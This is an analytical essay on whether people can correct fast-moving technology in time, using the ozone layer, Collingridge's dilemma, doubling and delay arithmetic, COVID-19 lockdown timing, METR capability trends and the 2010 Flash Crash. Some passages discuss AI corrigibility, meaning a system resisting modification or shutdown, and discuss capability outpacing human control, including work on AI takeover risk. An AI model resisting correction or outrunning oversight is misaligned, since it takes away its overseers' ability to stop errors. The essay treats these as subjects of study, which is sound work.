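# Reaction Time, Iteration Speed and the Human Ability to Correct the Course of Transformative Technology

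## What it takes to correct the course of a technology

Widely used technologies tend to have effects that their makers did not foresee, and societies have usually dealt with the harmful ones after they appeared. Car makers cleaned up exhaust fumes decades after cars had filled the roads, and governments banned pesticides that farmers had already sprayed for years. Whether this works depends largely on whether people can notice and fix a harm before it becomes permanent or ruinously expensive to undo. For about a century, sociologists and lawyers have written about the gap between the time people need to do this and the time they have. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed attention to this gap because developers release more capable systems every few months and some of those systems act faster than a person can follow.

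Correcting the course of a technology takes five steps. Someone has to detect that something is wrong, understand the cause, decide what to do and act on the decision. Then the action has to take effect, which can be the longest step. These steps are called the correction loop because remedies can be wrong too, so people have to monitor them just as they monitored the original technology.

The response time is how long the loop takes, from the first detectable sign of a problem until the remedy takes effect. The intervention window is the time between that sign and the point after which nobody can undo the problem without unacceptable expense or harm. Correction succeeds if the response time is shorter than the window. How long the window lasts depends a great deal on how fast the harm grows. It also depends on what people consider acceptable, so two people who agree on every date in a case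 can still disagree about whether it is too late.

### The ozone layer

The thinning of the ozone layer illustrates the loop well because each step has a date and the remedy is working. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are synthetic chemicals, in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) describes how CFC molecules circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting, then drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom destroys ozone over and over. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which damages DNA, so less ozone means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

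Molina and Rowland had worked this out from chemistry before anyone had seen an ozone hole, so in this case much of the understanding came before the detection.

Detection took another eleven years. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and a hundred units correspond to a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. Before 1979 nobody had recorded a concentration below 220. According to NASA, the lowest reading over Antarctica was 194 in 1979 and stayed in the 190s for several years, not far below 220. Then it dropped to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. Scientists of the British Antarctic Survey, using ground instruments at the Halley research station, reported only in 1985 that the ozone was thinning dramatically every spring. The satellite record now shows that it had first fallen below 220 six years earlier.

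Governments then moved quickly by the standards of diplomacy, adopting the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987. It came into force in 1989, and countries have since phased out almost 99% of the substances, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) co-sponsors a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 assessment's projection that the layer will return to 1980 values by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else.

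| Step | Date | Event | Years after the 1974 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 1974 | Molina and Rowland describe how CFCs could destroy ozone | 0 |
| Detect | 1985 | British scientists report the thinning over Antarctica | 11 |
| Decide | 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Act | 1989 | The Protocol comes into force and the phase-out proceeds | 15 |
| Take effect | about 2000 | Ozone-depleting substances peak in the Antarctic stratosphere | about 26 |
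| Take effect | about 2066 | Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level | about 92 |

Scientists, diplomats and legislators took up about 15 of those 92 years. The other 77 are mostly due to how long the chemicals persist. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) reports findings by US government scientists that the banned chemicals are still leaking out of old building insulation and landfills, and that their chlorine and bromine can stay in the air for decades to centuries. If governments had signed the treaty on the day of the Halley report, it would have come two years earlier. If they had signed it in 1974, it would have come thirteen years earlier, and the recovery would presumably have been shorter too, since each further year of production added more long-lived chemicals.

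Researchers have since found another error to correct. In the 1980s, the Protocol's negotiators exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, wrongly assuming that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) traces a delay in the recovery to these emissions. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from them and from space debris at up to a decade, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) already gives the 2070s as the expected date for the hole's recovery. The full text of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year, may change the estimate again.

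It is also hard to tell from one year to the next whether the remedy is working. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, with an average area of about 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The 2026 hole averaged about 25 million and was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. It was larger because the ring of polar winds was unusually strong. NOAA scientists estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger still with as much chlorine in the air as in 2000. Judging the treaty requires that comparison, which depends on a long record and a model of what would have happened otherwise. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) observed in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* that reports of recovery until then had rested largely on observations and broad comparisons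 with models.

A response time of some ninety years was good enough here because ozone re-forms once the chlorine is gone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, argues more generally that letting controls lag behind and then catch up counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime.

### Collingridge's dilemma

CFCs had been on sale for about four decades when the warning came. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, thought that such late warnings were inherent in how technologies develop. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he started from the premise that to avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. His "dilemma of control" is that both are seldom true at once. Early on, when a technology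 "can be controlled, not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify interfering with its development. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers cite this passage far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how cars worked and how people used them, but they had no way of foreseeing air pollution, leaded petrol or what mass driving would do to social life. Seventy years later anyone could list the problems, but change had become very difficult. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge called these two ways of failing the "prediction horn" and the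 "control horn". On the prediction horn, people try to act early and fail because they cannot predict the consequences. On the control horn, they wait for the consequences and fail because the technology has become rigid. Other technologies have come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this process entrenchment.

The dilemma is false if it is read as a law of nature. In the 1950s, scientists identified the smog that exhaust fumes form in sunlight, regulators followed, and cars became cleaner. Over the decades, industrial democracies have brought many pollutants under control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this record as refuting only the strongest version of the dilemma, and then examines which cases went well. It finds that a new technology is a weaker predictor of trouble than a new way of causing harm. A new kind of factory still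 burns fuel and emits substances that chemists already understand, so regulators can use that knowledge. The way CFCs cause harm was new, so scientists had to debate whether it was real while the industry argued that it was not, which led to delay. In nuclear power and civil aviation, nobody could calculate the risk of a rare disaster very well, but a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection.

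The same article puts artificial intelligence in a more difficult group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where both knowledge and control are limited. Each of these names covers a loose collection of methods and uses, so the risks are hard to predict and a rule can easily target the wrong thing. However, the classification was made well before the current generation of AI systems and rests on a fairly quick sketch.

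### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge gave up on prediction. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that nobody can prove a decision right, and he thought that people who choose among new technologies usually cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. But they can make decisions whose mistakes are easy to fix, which he called corrigible. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can also undo quickly and cheaply.

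That definition has four parts, and CFCs do badly on most of them. The monitoring cost is what it takes to keep looking for errors, which for ozone meant decades of measurements from the ground and from satellites. The error cost is the harm the mistake does while it lasts, here the extra ultraviolet light and its effects on health and crops. The response time is most of a century, and it stands out among the four because no amount of money would have removed the CFCs from the stratosphere. The control cost, which Collingridge defined as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, was the cost of replacing chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and sprays around the world.

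Genus and Stirling distinguish corrigibility from controllability, a broader idea in Collingridge's work. A specific error may be easy to repair while society still has little say over where the technology is heading. Where nobody can estimate control costs in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less capital would be lost if the choice proved wrong. He also favoured many small units over a few giant ones, and accepted that this would often mean giving up economies of scale.

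In AI safety, a system is called corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it try to modify it, retrain it or switch it off. Collingridge used the word to describe human decisions. Suppose that hospitals and banks rebuild all their work around an AI system that is corrigible in the AI-safety sense. The decision to depend on it would still not be corrigible in Collingridge's sense, because switching the system off would disrupt hospitals and banks too badly for anyone to do it.

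The philosopher Croy thinks that Collingridge's advice undermines itself. Collingridge admitted that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer cannot spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors. Deciding how much to spend requires estimates of what monitoring and errors will cost. By Collingridge's own account, nobody can make such estimates early on, when corrigibility is supposed to do the most good. If engineers in 1908 could not foresee that cars would pollute the air, they could not have priced the monitoring of air pollution either, and they lacked the instruments for it anyway.

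Croy adds that knowing we will make mistakes proves very little, since the mistakes might be rare or trivial. Keeping options open doesn't work as a guide either, because every choice closes some options and opens others. People want more *desirable* options, and identifying those again requires prediction. He also argues that speed is sometimes worth more than flexibility, and gives the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS as examples.

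Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how the system will interact with the world. Croy replies that people build technologies to get benefits that exceed the costs, and that whether flexibility is worthwhile depends on the world as well as the system.

Croy has the stronger argument about budgets, but a narrower version of Collingridge's point still holds. People can often tell that a choice will be hard to reverse long before they know whether they will want to reverse it. Seeing the harm from CFCs took a theory of ozone chemistry, but people could have predicted without it that a gas which hardly reacts with anything would be hard to get back once it had escaped. To decide how much to spend on an alternative, however, people also need some idea of how bad the mistake might be.

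Croy's remedy is modest. He asks that the alternatives under development always include some corrigible ones, and drops the demand that every technology be corrigible. How much weight the corrigible ones deserve depends on how much people know. If people know nothing, they have no reason to prefer any path and might as well pick at random or split the money evenly. If they know a little, variety makes sense. As predictions start to come true, the case for a particular path gets stronger, and if experience points to serious dangers, it can justify a slow and correctable approach for that technology. Most real cases lie in between. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Croy's approach is sensible, but it assumes that several paths stay open long enough for people to learn how they differ, which may not be true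 of a fast-moving technology.

### Lag, pacing and two kinds of speed

The idea that society lags behind its technology is older than Collingridge. The American sociologist William Ogburn called it "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that machines and other material things change first and the related laws and customs adjust later, with a period of maladjustment in between. Factory machinery, for instance, was injuring workers long before legislators set up schemes to compensate them. Later writers on law and technology describe a "pacing problem", the claim that laws and regulations are increasingly unable to keep up with innovation. Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally, though he was fairly optimistic about this. Others object that this view is too one-sided,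 because governments also adopt new technology and societies shape the tools they use.

Collingridge's dilemma is that people learn about a technology's effects after the easiest time to control it has passed. This would apply even to a technology that took a century to mature. The pacing problem, which is easily confused with it, concerns how fast technology changes relative to the people and institutions responding to it. It gets worse under asymmetric acceleration, when technology speeds up but human deliberation and institutional schedules do not. A society might cope with learning late as long as the technology changes little while people deliberate, as was more or less the case with CFCs.

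"Speed" can mean two things. Development speed is how fast new and more capable versions of a technology appear. Operating speed is how fast a deployed system acts, and an action can take anywhere from milliseconds to days. A share-trading program may place thousands of orders in a second and run unchanged for years. Phones are the opposite, because makers release new models every year but a phone mostly acts only when its owner taps it.

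When operating speed is high, a single incident may do all its damage before anyone detects it. High development speed causes a different problem, because researchers may work out what is wrong with one version only after most people have moved on to the next, where the finding may not hold. An automatic cut-off can help with operating speed, but it doesn't give a legislature more time between versions.

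Current AI raises both problems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make one by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further on human judgements and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so developers have to test it to find out much of what it can do. They then either run it on their own servers and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers can alter or withdraw a model on their own servers, but they cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

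Many customers now run these models as agents. An agent is a model inside a software loop. The model produces an instruction, such as to run some code or send an email, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then produces the next instruction, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. A step may take a few seconds, and one company can run thousands of agents at once. The developer is usually already training the next model, and may release it while outside researchers are still studying how agents built on the last one behave.

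## How growth rate and delay determine the time left to act

The value of a year-long study of one version of a technology depends on how much has changed by the time the study ends. For anything that doubles at regular intervals, simple arithmetic gives the amount of change. The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each assumes that a single quantity, such as the number of people with an infection, keeps doubling at the same pace until a remedy stops it.

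### Growth during a delay

Call the doubling time T and the length of the delay L. The delay contains L/T doublings, so the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Suppose people take 36 months to respond to a growing quantity. If it doubles every 7 months, it doubles a little over five times before they respond and ends up about 35 times as large. If it doubles every 4 months, it doubles nine times and ends up 512 times as large. The faster process doubles less than twice as often as the slower one, but it grows more than fourteen times as much.

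To hold growth to 35 times when the quantity doubles every 4 months, people would have to respond in less than 21 months. Response time has to shrink in proportion to the doubling time to keep the damage the same. An extra month of deliberation adds about 10% to a quantity that doubles every 7 months and 19% to one that doubles every 4.

### Counting the window in doublings

The same arithmetic gives the intervention window. Let D be the level at which someone could first detect a problem and H the level at which it becomes irreversible. The quantity has to grow by a factor of H/D to get from one to the other, which takes log2(H/D) doublings. ("Log2" is the number of times one must double 1 to reach a given number, so log2 of 64 is 6.) Each doubling lasts T, so the window is

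W = T × log2(H/D)

Suppose a problem doubles every 4 months and becomes irreversible at 64 times the level at which people can first detect it. The time left to correct it is six doublings, or 24 months, so a response that takes 20 months succeeds with 4 months to spare. If the technology is more opaque and people can detect the problem only at four times the original detection level, two of the six doublings pass before anyone can notice it. That leaves 16 months, and the 20-month response fails.

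| Case | Doubling time | H/D | Window | Level when a 20-month response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 months | 64 | 24 months | half of H |
| More opaque | 4 months | 16 | 16 months | 2 times H |
| Faster | 3 months | 64 | 18 months | 1.6 times H |
| Faster and more opaque | 3 months | 16 | 12 months | 6.3 times H |

The time left to act is the number of doublings that remain when a problem is detected, multiplied by the length of each doubling. Opacity reduces the number by delaying detection, and faster growth shortens each doubling. The same improvement in monitoring therefore adds less time when growth is faster. An instrument that detects a problem at half the previous level adds one doubling of warning, which is seven months in the slower process and four in the faster one.

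Disagreements about how much harm is acceptable also affect the time left to act less than one might expect. Being willing to tolerate twice as much harm adds only one doubling time. If harm doubles every four months, that is four more months.

The formula assumes, optimistically, that the remedy stops growth completely on the day it takes effect. It also holds the response time constant when opacity increases, though people who cannot see what a system is doing will probably take longer to understand the problem as well as to notice it.

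### Steering with old information

So far the remedy has been a single decisive act, like a ban. Much real correction is continuous. A central bank raises interest rates, looks at inflation some months later and adjusts again. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course, has a standard way to describe this:

x'(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Here x is how far the system has strayed from where people want it, and x'(t) is how fast that deviation is changing at time t. Without correction, the deviation grows at rate a, which equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time. People push back with strength k, called the gain, but they respond to the deviation as it was τ earlier, because measuring, deciding and acting take that long.

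Without a delay, the deviation changes at rate a − k, so any gain k larger than a makes it shrink. With a delay, a push can also be too hard. A strong push may arrive after the deviation has already shrunk and drive the system past its target. The next push, also late, then drives it too far back.

To find the longest tolerable delay, look for the borderline case in which the swings neither grow nor die out. Substituting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions, k·cos(ωτ) = a and k·sin(ωτ) = ω. Squaring and adding them gives ω² = k² − a², and so the borderline delay is

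τ* = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

The system is unstable at any longer delay. The maximum delay is about 0.6/a when the gain is 2a, and only 0.28/a when the gain is 5a. As the gain falls towards a, the maximum delay rises towards 1/a but never reaches it. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that no gain of this kind stabilises the system once the delay is 1/a or longer. So aτ must stay below 1, which means the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

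With a doubling time of 4 months, the limit on the delay is 5.8 months. The 20-month response in the starting case lasted five doublings and still succeeded because it had to work only once. Nobody could steer the same process continuously by reacting in proportion to readings 20 months old. When the delay is close to the limit, the only gains that work are barely stronger than the growth they oppose, so the deviation shrinks very slowly and a small misjudgement of a is enough to lose control.

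The figure of 1.44 applies to this simple rule, and more sophisticated rules tolerate longer delays. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives an example with a growth rate of 0.1081, where the best possible linear controller can handle any delay up to about 18.3 time units, compared with about 9.3 under the simple limit of 1/a. The more sophisticated controller roughly doubles the tolerable delay in this example, but the limit still shrinks as growth speeds up.

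### Balancing a stick

Anyone can try this by balancing a stick on an open palm. A stick that leans a little soon leans more, and the person balancing it needs a few tenths of a second to see the lean, process it and move a hand. Short sticks are harder to balance than long ones because they fall faster.

In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) had 27 people balance a simulated stick on a screen with a computer mouse and lengthened the delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the delay, as the theory predicts. For a controller that responds to both the angle of the stick and how fast the angle is changing, the minimum length is ¾gτ², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and τ is the delay. Equivalently, the delay must be shorter than about two of the stick's doubling times. This limit is looser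 than 1.44 doubling times because the controller also uses the stick's speed, which is a crude forecast of where it is going.

Kovacs and colleagues also calculated how errors in the strength of a controller's response affect the length of the shortest stick it can balance. In one case, the minimum was 0.707 metres with perfect control, 1.665 metres if the response to the angle could be off by 10%, and 6.432 metres if it could be off by 50%. A person with a fairly typical delay and slightly unreliable responses therefore needs a stick more than twice as long, which falls much more slowly.

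For a delay of about 0.23 seconds, the formula gives a minimum stick length of 39 centimetres, yet expert balancers with that delay can keep a stick of about 30 centimetres upright for four minutes. A plausible explanation is that they predict as well as react. Kovacs and colleagues describe how, over weeks to years of practice, the nervous system builds an internal model that predicts the sensory consequences of a movement.

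### Acting on a forecast

Engineers use prediction in the same way to compensate for delay. In the scheme that Kunisch and Rodrigues analyse, the controller estimates the present state from a few sensors. It then runs a model of the system forward by the length of the delay, including the corrections already on their way, and computes its next correction for the predicted state. If the model and measurements are perfect, the system is in that state when the correction arrives, and the delay does not affect stability.

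Exponential growth is hard to forecast because an error in the estimate of the present level grows as fast as the quantity itself. If that estimate is off by 1%, the forecast is off by 32% of the starting level after five doublings, and by more than five times the starting level after nine. A small mistake about the growth rate also leads to a large error. Someone who assumes a doubling time of 4 months will expect 32-fold growth over 20 months, but if the true doubling time is 3.5 months, the quantity will grow more than 52-fold.

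Leong and Doyle (2016) show in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that any controller's worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(aτ). This equals 2^(τ/T), the factor by which the deviation would grow during the delay. For a light stick 1.5 metres long and a delay of 0.3 seconds, their formula gives a factor of at least 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long, with the same delay, the factor is at least 6.5.

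Those figures apply to someone who watches a point high on the stick. Looking lower down makes the noise problem worse, because certain points on a moving stick can look stationary. A bad vantage point therefore adds to the difficulty caused by slow reactions, and it hinders even a fast controller.

Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs was a successful forecast of this sort, but they knew the relevant chemistry. Control engineers usually start with an equation for the system they want to control, and Collingridge complained that nobody has such an equation for a technology when it is new.

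### Earlier lockdowns in 2020

Epidemics are a good test of the arithmetic because infections double, governments respond late and health authorities keep counts. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled how the virus spread within and between 3,142 US counties, and fitted the model to the cases and deaths reported from 21 February to 3 May 2020. They then reran the model with the transmission rates from 15 March onward shifted one or two weeks earlier.

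According to the study's preprint, acting one week earlier would have prevented about 54% (95% interval 44% to 64%) of the deaths reported nationwide by 3 May, or some 35,000 deaths. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 89%.

If each week of delay multiplies deaths by the same factor, the two-week result should follow from the one-week result. In the simulation, acting one week earlier prevented 85.6% of deaths in the New York metropolitan area, leaving 14.4%. Acting two weeks earlier should then leave 14.4% of 14.4%, or about 2.1%, which is close to the simulated 2.2%. These figures imply a doubling time of about two and a half days. The national figures fit less well. Under the same rule, acting two weeks earlier would prevent 79% of deaths, but the simulated figure was 89%. The difference is not too surprising, given that transmission varied by county and from day to day.

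*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports similar results from a simulation for England. Measures one week earlier would have cut laboratory-confirmed cases by an estimated 74% by 1 June, and measures two weeks earlier by 93%. Again, the second week has about the same proportional effect as the first, since two successive cuts of 74% leave about 7% of cases.

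This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models of an early epidemic assume exponential growth. We can use the data mostly to measure how fast the epidemic grew, and we can't observe the same country under two different lockdown dates. Pei and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that uncertainty, economic worries and logistics would have made earlier action harder than their simulations assume. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the preprint, adds that the model lumps all the control measures together, which limits its use for choosing among them, and that the results apply mainly to dense cities.

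Some contrary evidence comes from *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, which reports that the timing of orders, treated as a continuous variable, shifted the date of the peak by only about a day. The effect was relatively strong for regions that acted late, so an order may do much less after a certain date. However, the date of a peak does not show its height, and exponential growth during a delay mainly affects how many people fall ill.

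Another simulation by Pei and colleagues comes closer to the problem of acting on old information. In it, every county relaxed its measures on 4 May, each infected person then infected 1.5 others on average, and authorities waited two or three weeks before tightening again. Confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks after the relaxation because they still reflected the earlier restrictions. In the model, an average of nine days passed between a person becoming contagious and a test confirming the infection. Officials would have seen cases falling while the epidemic was already growing again. Waiting three weeks instead of two added about 32,000 deaths by 1 July.

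Learning more about a disease before choosing a drastic measure is sometimes the best plan. But for an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 did at first, *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* concludes that "there is effectively no time to learn" before a decision is necessary. Strong measures have to come first to create time for learning.

### How fast AI capability doubles

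AI researchers have no measure of progress as obvious as the number of infections in an epidemic. One widely used candidate is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly from software engineering and research, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Because task length is measured in human working time, a time horizon of one hour indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

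In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the time horizon of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, came out at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. How fast the horizon doubles depends on where one starts counting:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Window of six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 39 months |
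| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 26 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 17 months |

METR describes the long-run doubling time as about seven months. The last two columns apply the formulas above to METR's doubling times, which vary enough to change whether the response in the starting case arrives in time. A 20-month response would fit easily into six doublings on the longest trend and fairly comfortably on the trend since 2023, but it would come too late on the trend since 2024, even without any added opacity.

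Choosing among these figures is difficult. The shortest is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for it. It also fell from 109 to 89 days when METR revised its tasks, though the models had not changed. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the figure since 2019 averages over a period in which growth may have sped up, so it could easily understate how fast growth is now.

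Later estimates fall between the extremes. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. For now, four months seems a reasonable working figure, though it depends heavily on the tasks used.

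METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure AI progress. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In the spring of 2026, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The trend is therefore hardest to measure among the most capable models, where a change of pace would matter most.

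METR's tasks are also less messy than most paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A system that succeeds half the time is not dependable either. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

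### What the doubling model leaves out

Suppose that METR's trend is exactly right. It still would not give anyone an intervention window, because a doubling of capability is not a doubling of harm. A model that can handle two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks does not do twice the damage. What it does depends on how many people use it, what they let it connect to and what safeguards surround it. Harm may barely move through several doublings of capability and then jump once models can complete some particular dangerous task. Levels D and H are levels of harm, and nobody has established which time horizon corresponds to either. (Other measures of AI progress have the same problem.)

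Growth may also flatten. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and AI progress might slow as computing power becomes harder to add. If growth levels off below H, the window never closes. It is hard to tell from early data whether a ceiling exists. On the standard S-shaped curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling is still growing at 99% of its unrestrained rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is growing at 90%. An observer would need very precise measurements to notice the slowdown. Growth can also speed up, in which case a window calculated from past doublings is too long.

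Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) raises a more basic objection. It compares the interval between significant changes to deployed AI systems with the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. The paper points out that AI is not necessarily getting further out of control when changes arrive faster than responses.

They define the gap as capability minus control, where control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt what AI systems do. The gap widens when capability rises faster than control, which depends on the size of the changes in each as well as their frequency. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months, and each adds one unit of capability. Regulators take a year to respond, but each response adds five units of control. Capability then rises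 by four units a year and control by five, so the gap narrows by one unit a year even though there are four releases for every response.

Existing restrictions may also cover the new version. A more capable AI system still cannot move a bank's money directly if, like the previous version, it has no access to the bank's payment network. A developer can postpone a release until the safeguards are ready, and so partly controls the interval between changes.

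A gap can widen for years and stay within a safe margin, or it may have been too large from the start without ever widening. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that repeated lag becomes worrying when developers deploy significant changes before anyone can assess or contain their effects. But they argue that someone has to examine the actual deployment process to find out whether this is happening.

The logic is right, but the example with regulators depends on each release adding the same amount. If capability instead doubles every four releases, responses that each add five units will eventually fall behind, however large five units seemed at first. Safeguards would have to grow in proportion to keep up.

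The window formula can take this into account. Suppose that safeguards improve so that society can withstand twice as much every S months, which means that H itself doubles every S months. The quantity then has to catch a moving target, and the window becomes

W = log2(H/D) / (1/T − 1/S)

In the starting case, where capability doubles every 4 months, safeguards that double in strength every 12 months stretch the window from 24 months to 36. In the more opaque case, they stretch it from 16 months to 24, so the 20-month response now succeeds instead of failing. If safeguards double as fast as capability, the window never closes. Whether AI is closer to the 16-month case or the 24-month one depends on how fast safeguards strengthen relative to capability. METR has a rough estimate of how fast one kind of capability doubles, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that neither capability nor control has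 an agreed scale on which to compare them.

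## Systems that act faster than people can react

METR's doubling times are measured in months, which leaves people time to discuss a response. But when a deployed system can do damage in minutes or seconds, any correction has to come from someone already watching or a mechanism already in place.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later. But they may do so only long after the machine has finished its task, just as drivers who see a wall may hit it before they can brake.

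Wiener added that being able to stop a machine is not enough. Patients with locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles but cannot stand up, because they do not receive signals about their body's position. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but not realize until too late that they should use it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs at full output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months late that he should have stopped production. The factory outpaces its owner because his information arrives late, even though nothing in it has to happen in milliseconds.

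Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance. Control may require less than that, since someone who knows nothing about trains can still pull the emergency brake if they know when to pull it.

### How quickly drivers take over

Some of the best measurements of human reactions to a failing machine come from experiments on automated driving, in which the software drives until it reaches its limits and a person then has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after the alarm or the event on the road. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 90 metres in that time.

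Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups and conditions. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In general, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, which suggests that the figures partly measure how fast people chose to respond rather than how fast they could. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already been through one takeover were a second faster the next time.

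Almost all of these studies used simulators, where drivers are in no danger. The averages also hide the slow drivers, whom designers have to allow for, and drivers varied more in the conditions with longer averages. According to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. The measured time ends at the driver's first action, whether or not it is the right one.

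Even so, drivers have a fairly easy version of the problem, because they can usually see the obstacle and have practised braking and steering for years. People take much longer when they first have to find out what is wrong.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is a report on the crash by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate US futures and shares. It begins its account with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index and which trades on the Chicago exchange CME.

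Prices had been falling all day and buyers were scarce when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours over a sale of this size, with people handling part of it.

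| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software halts trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
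| By about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

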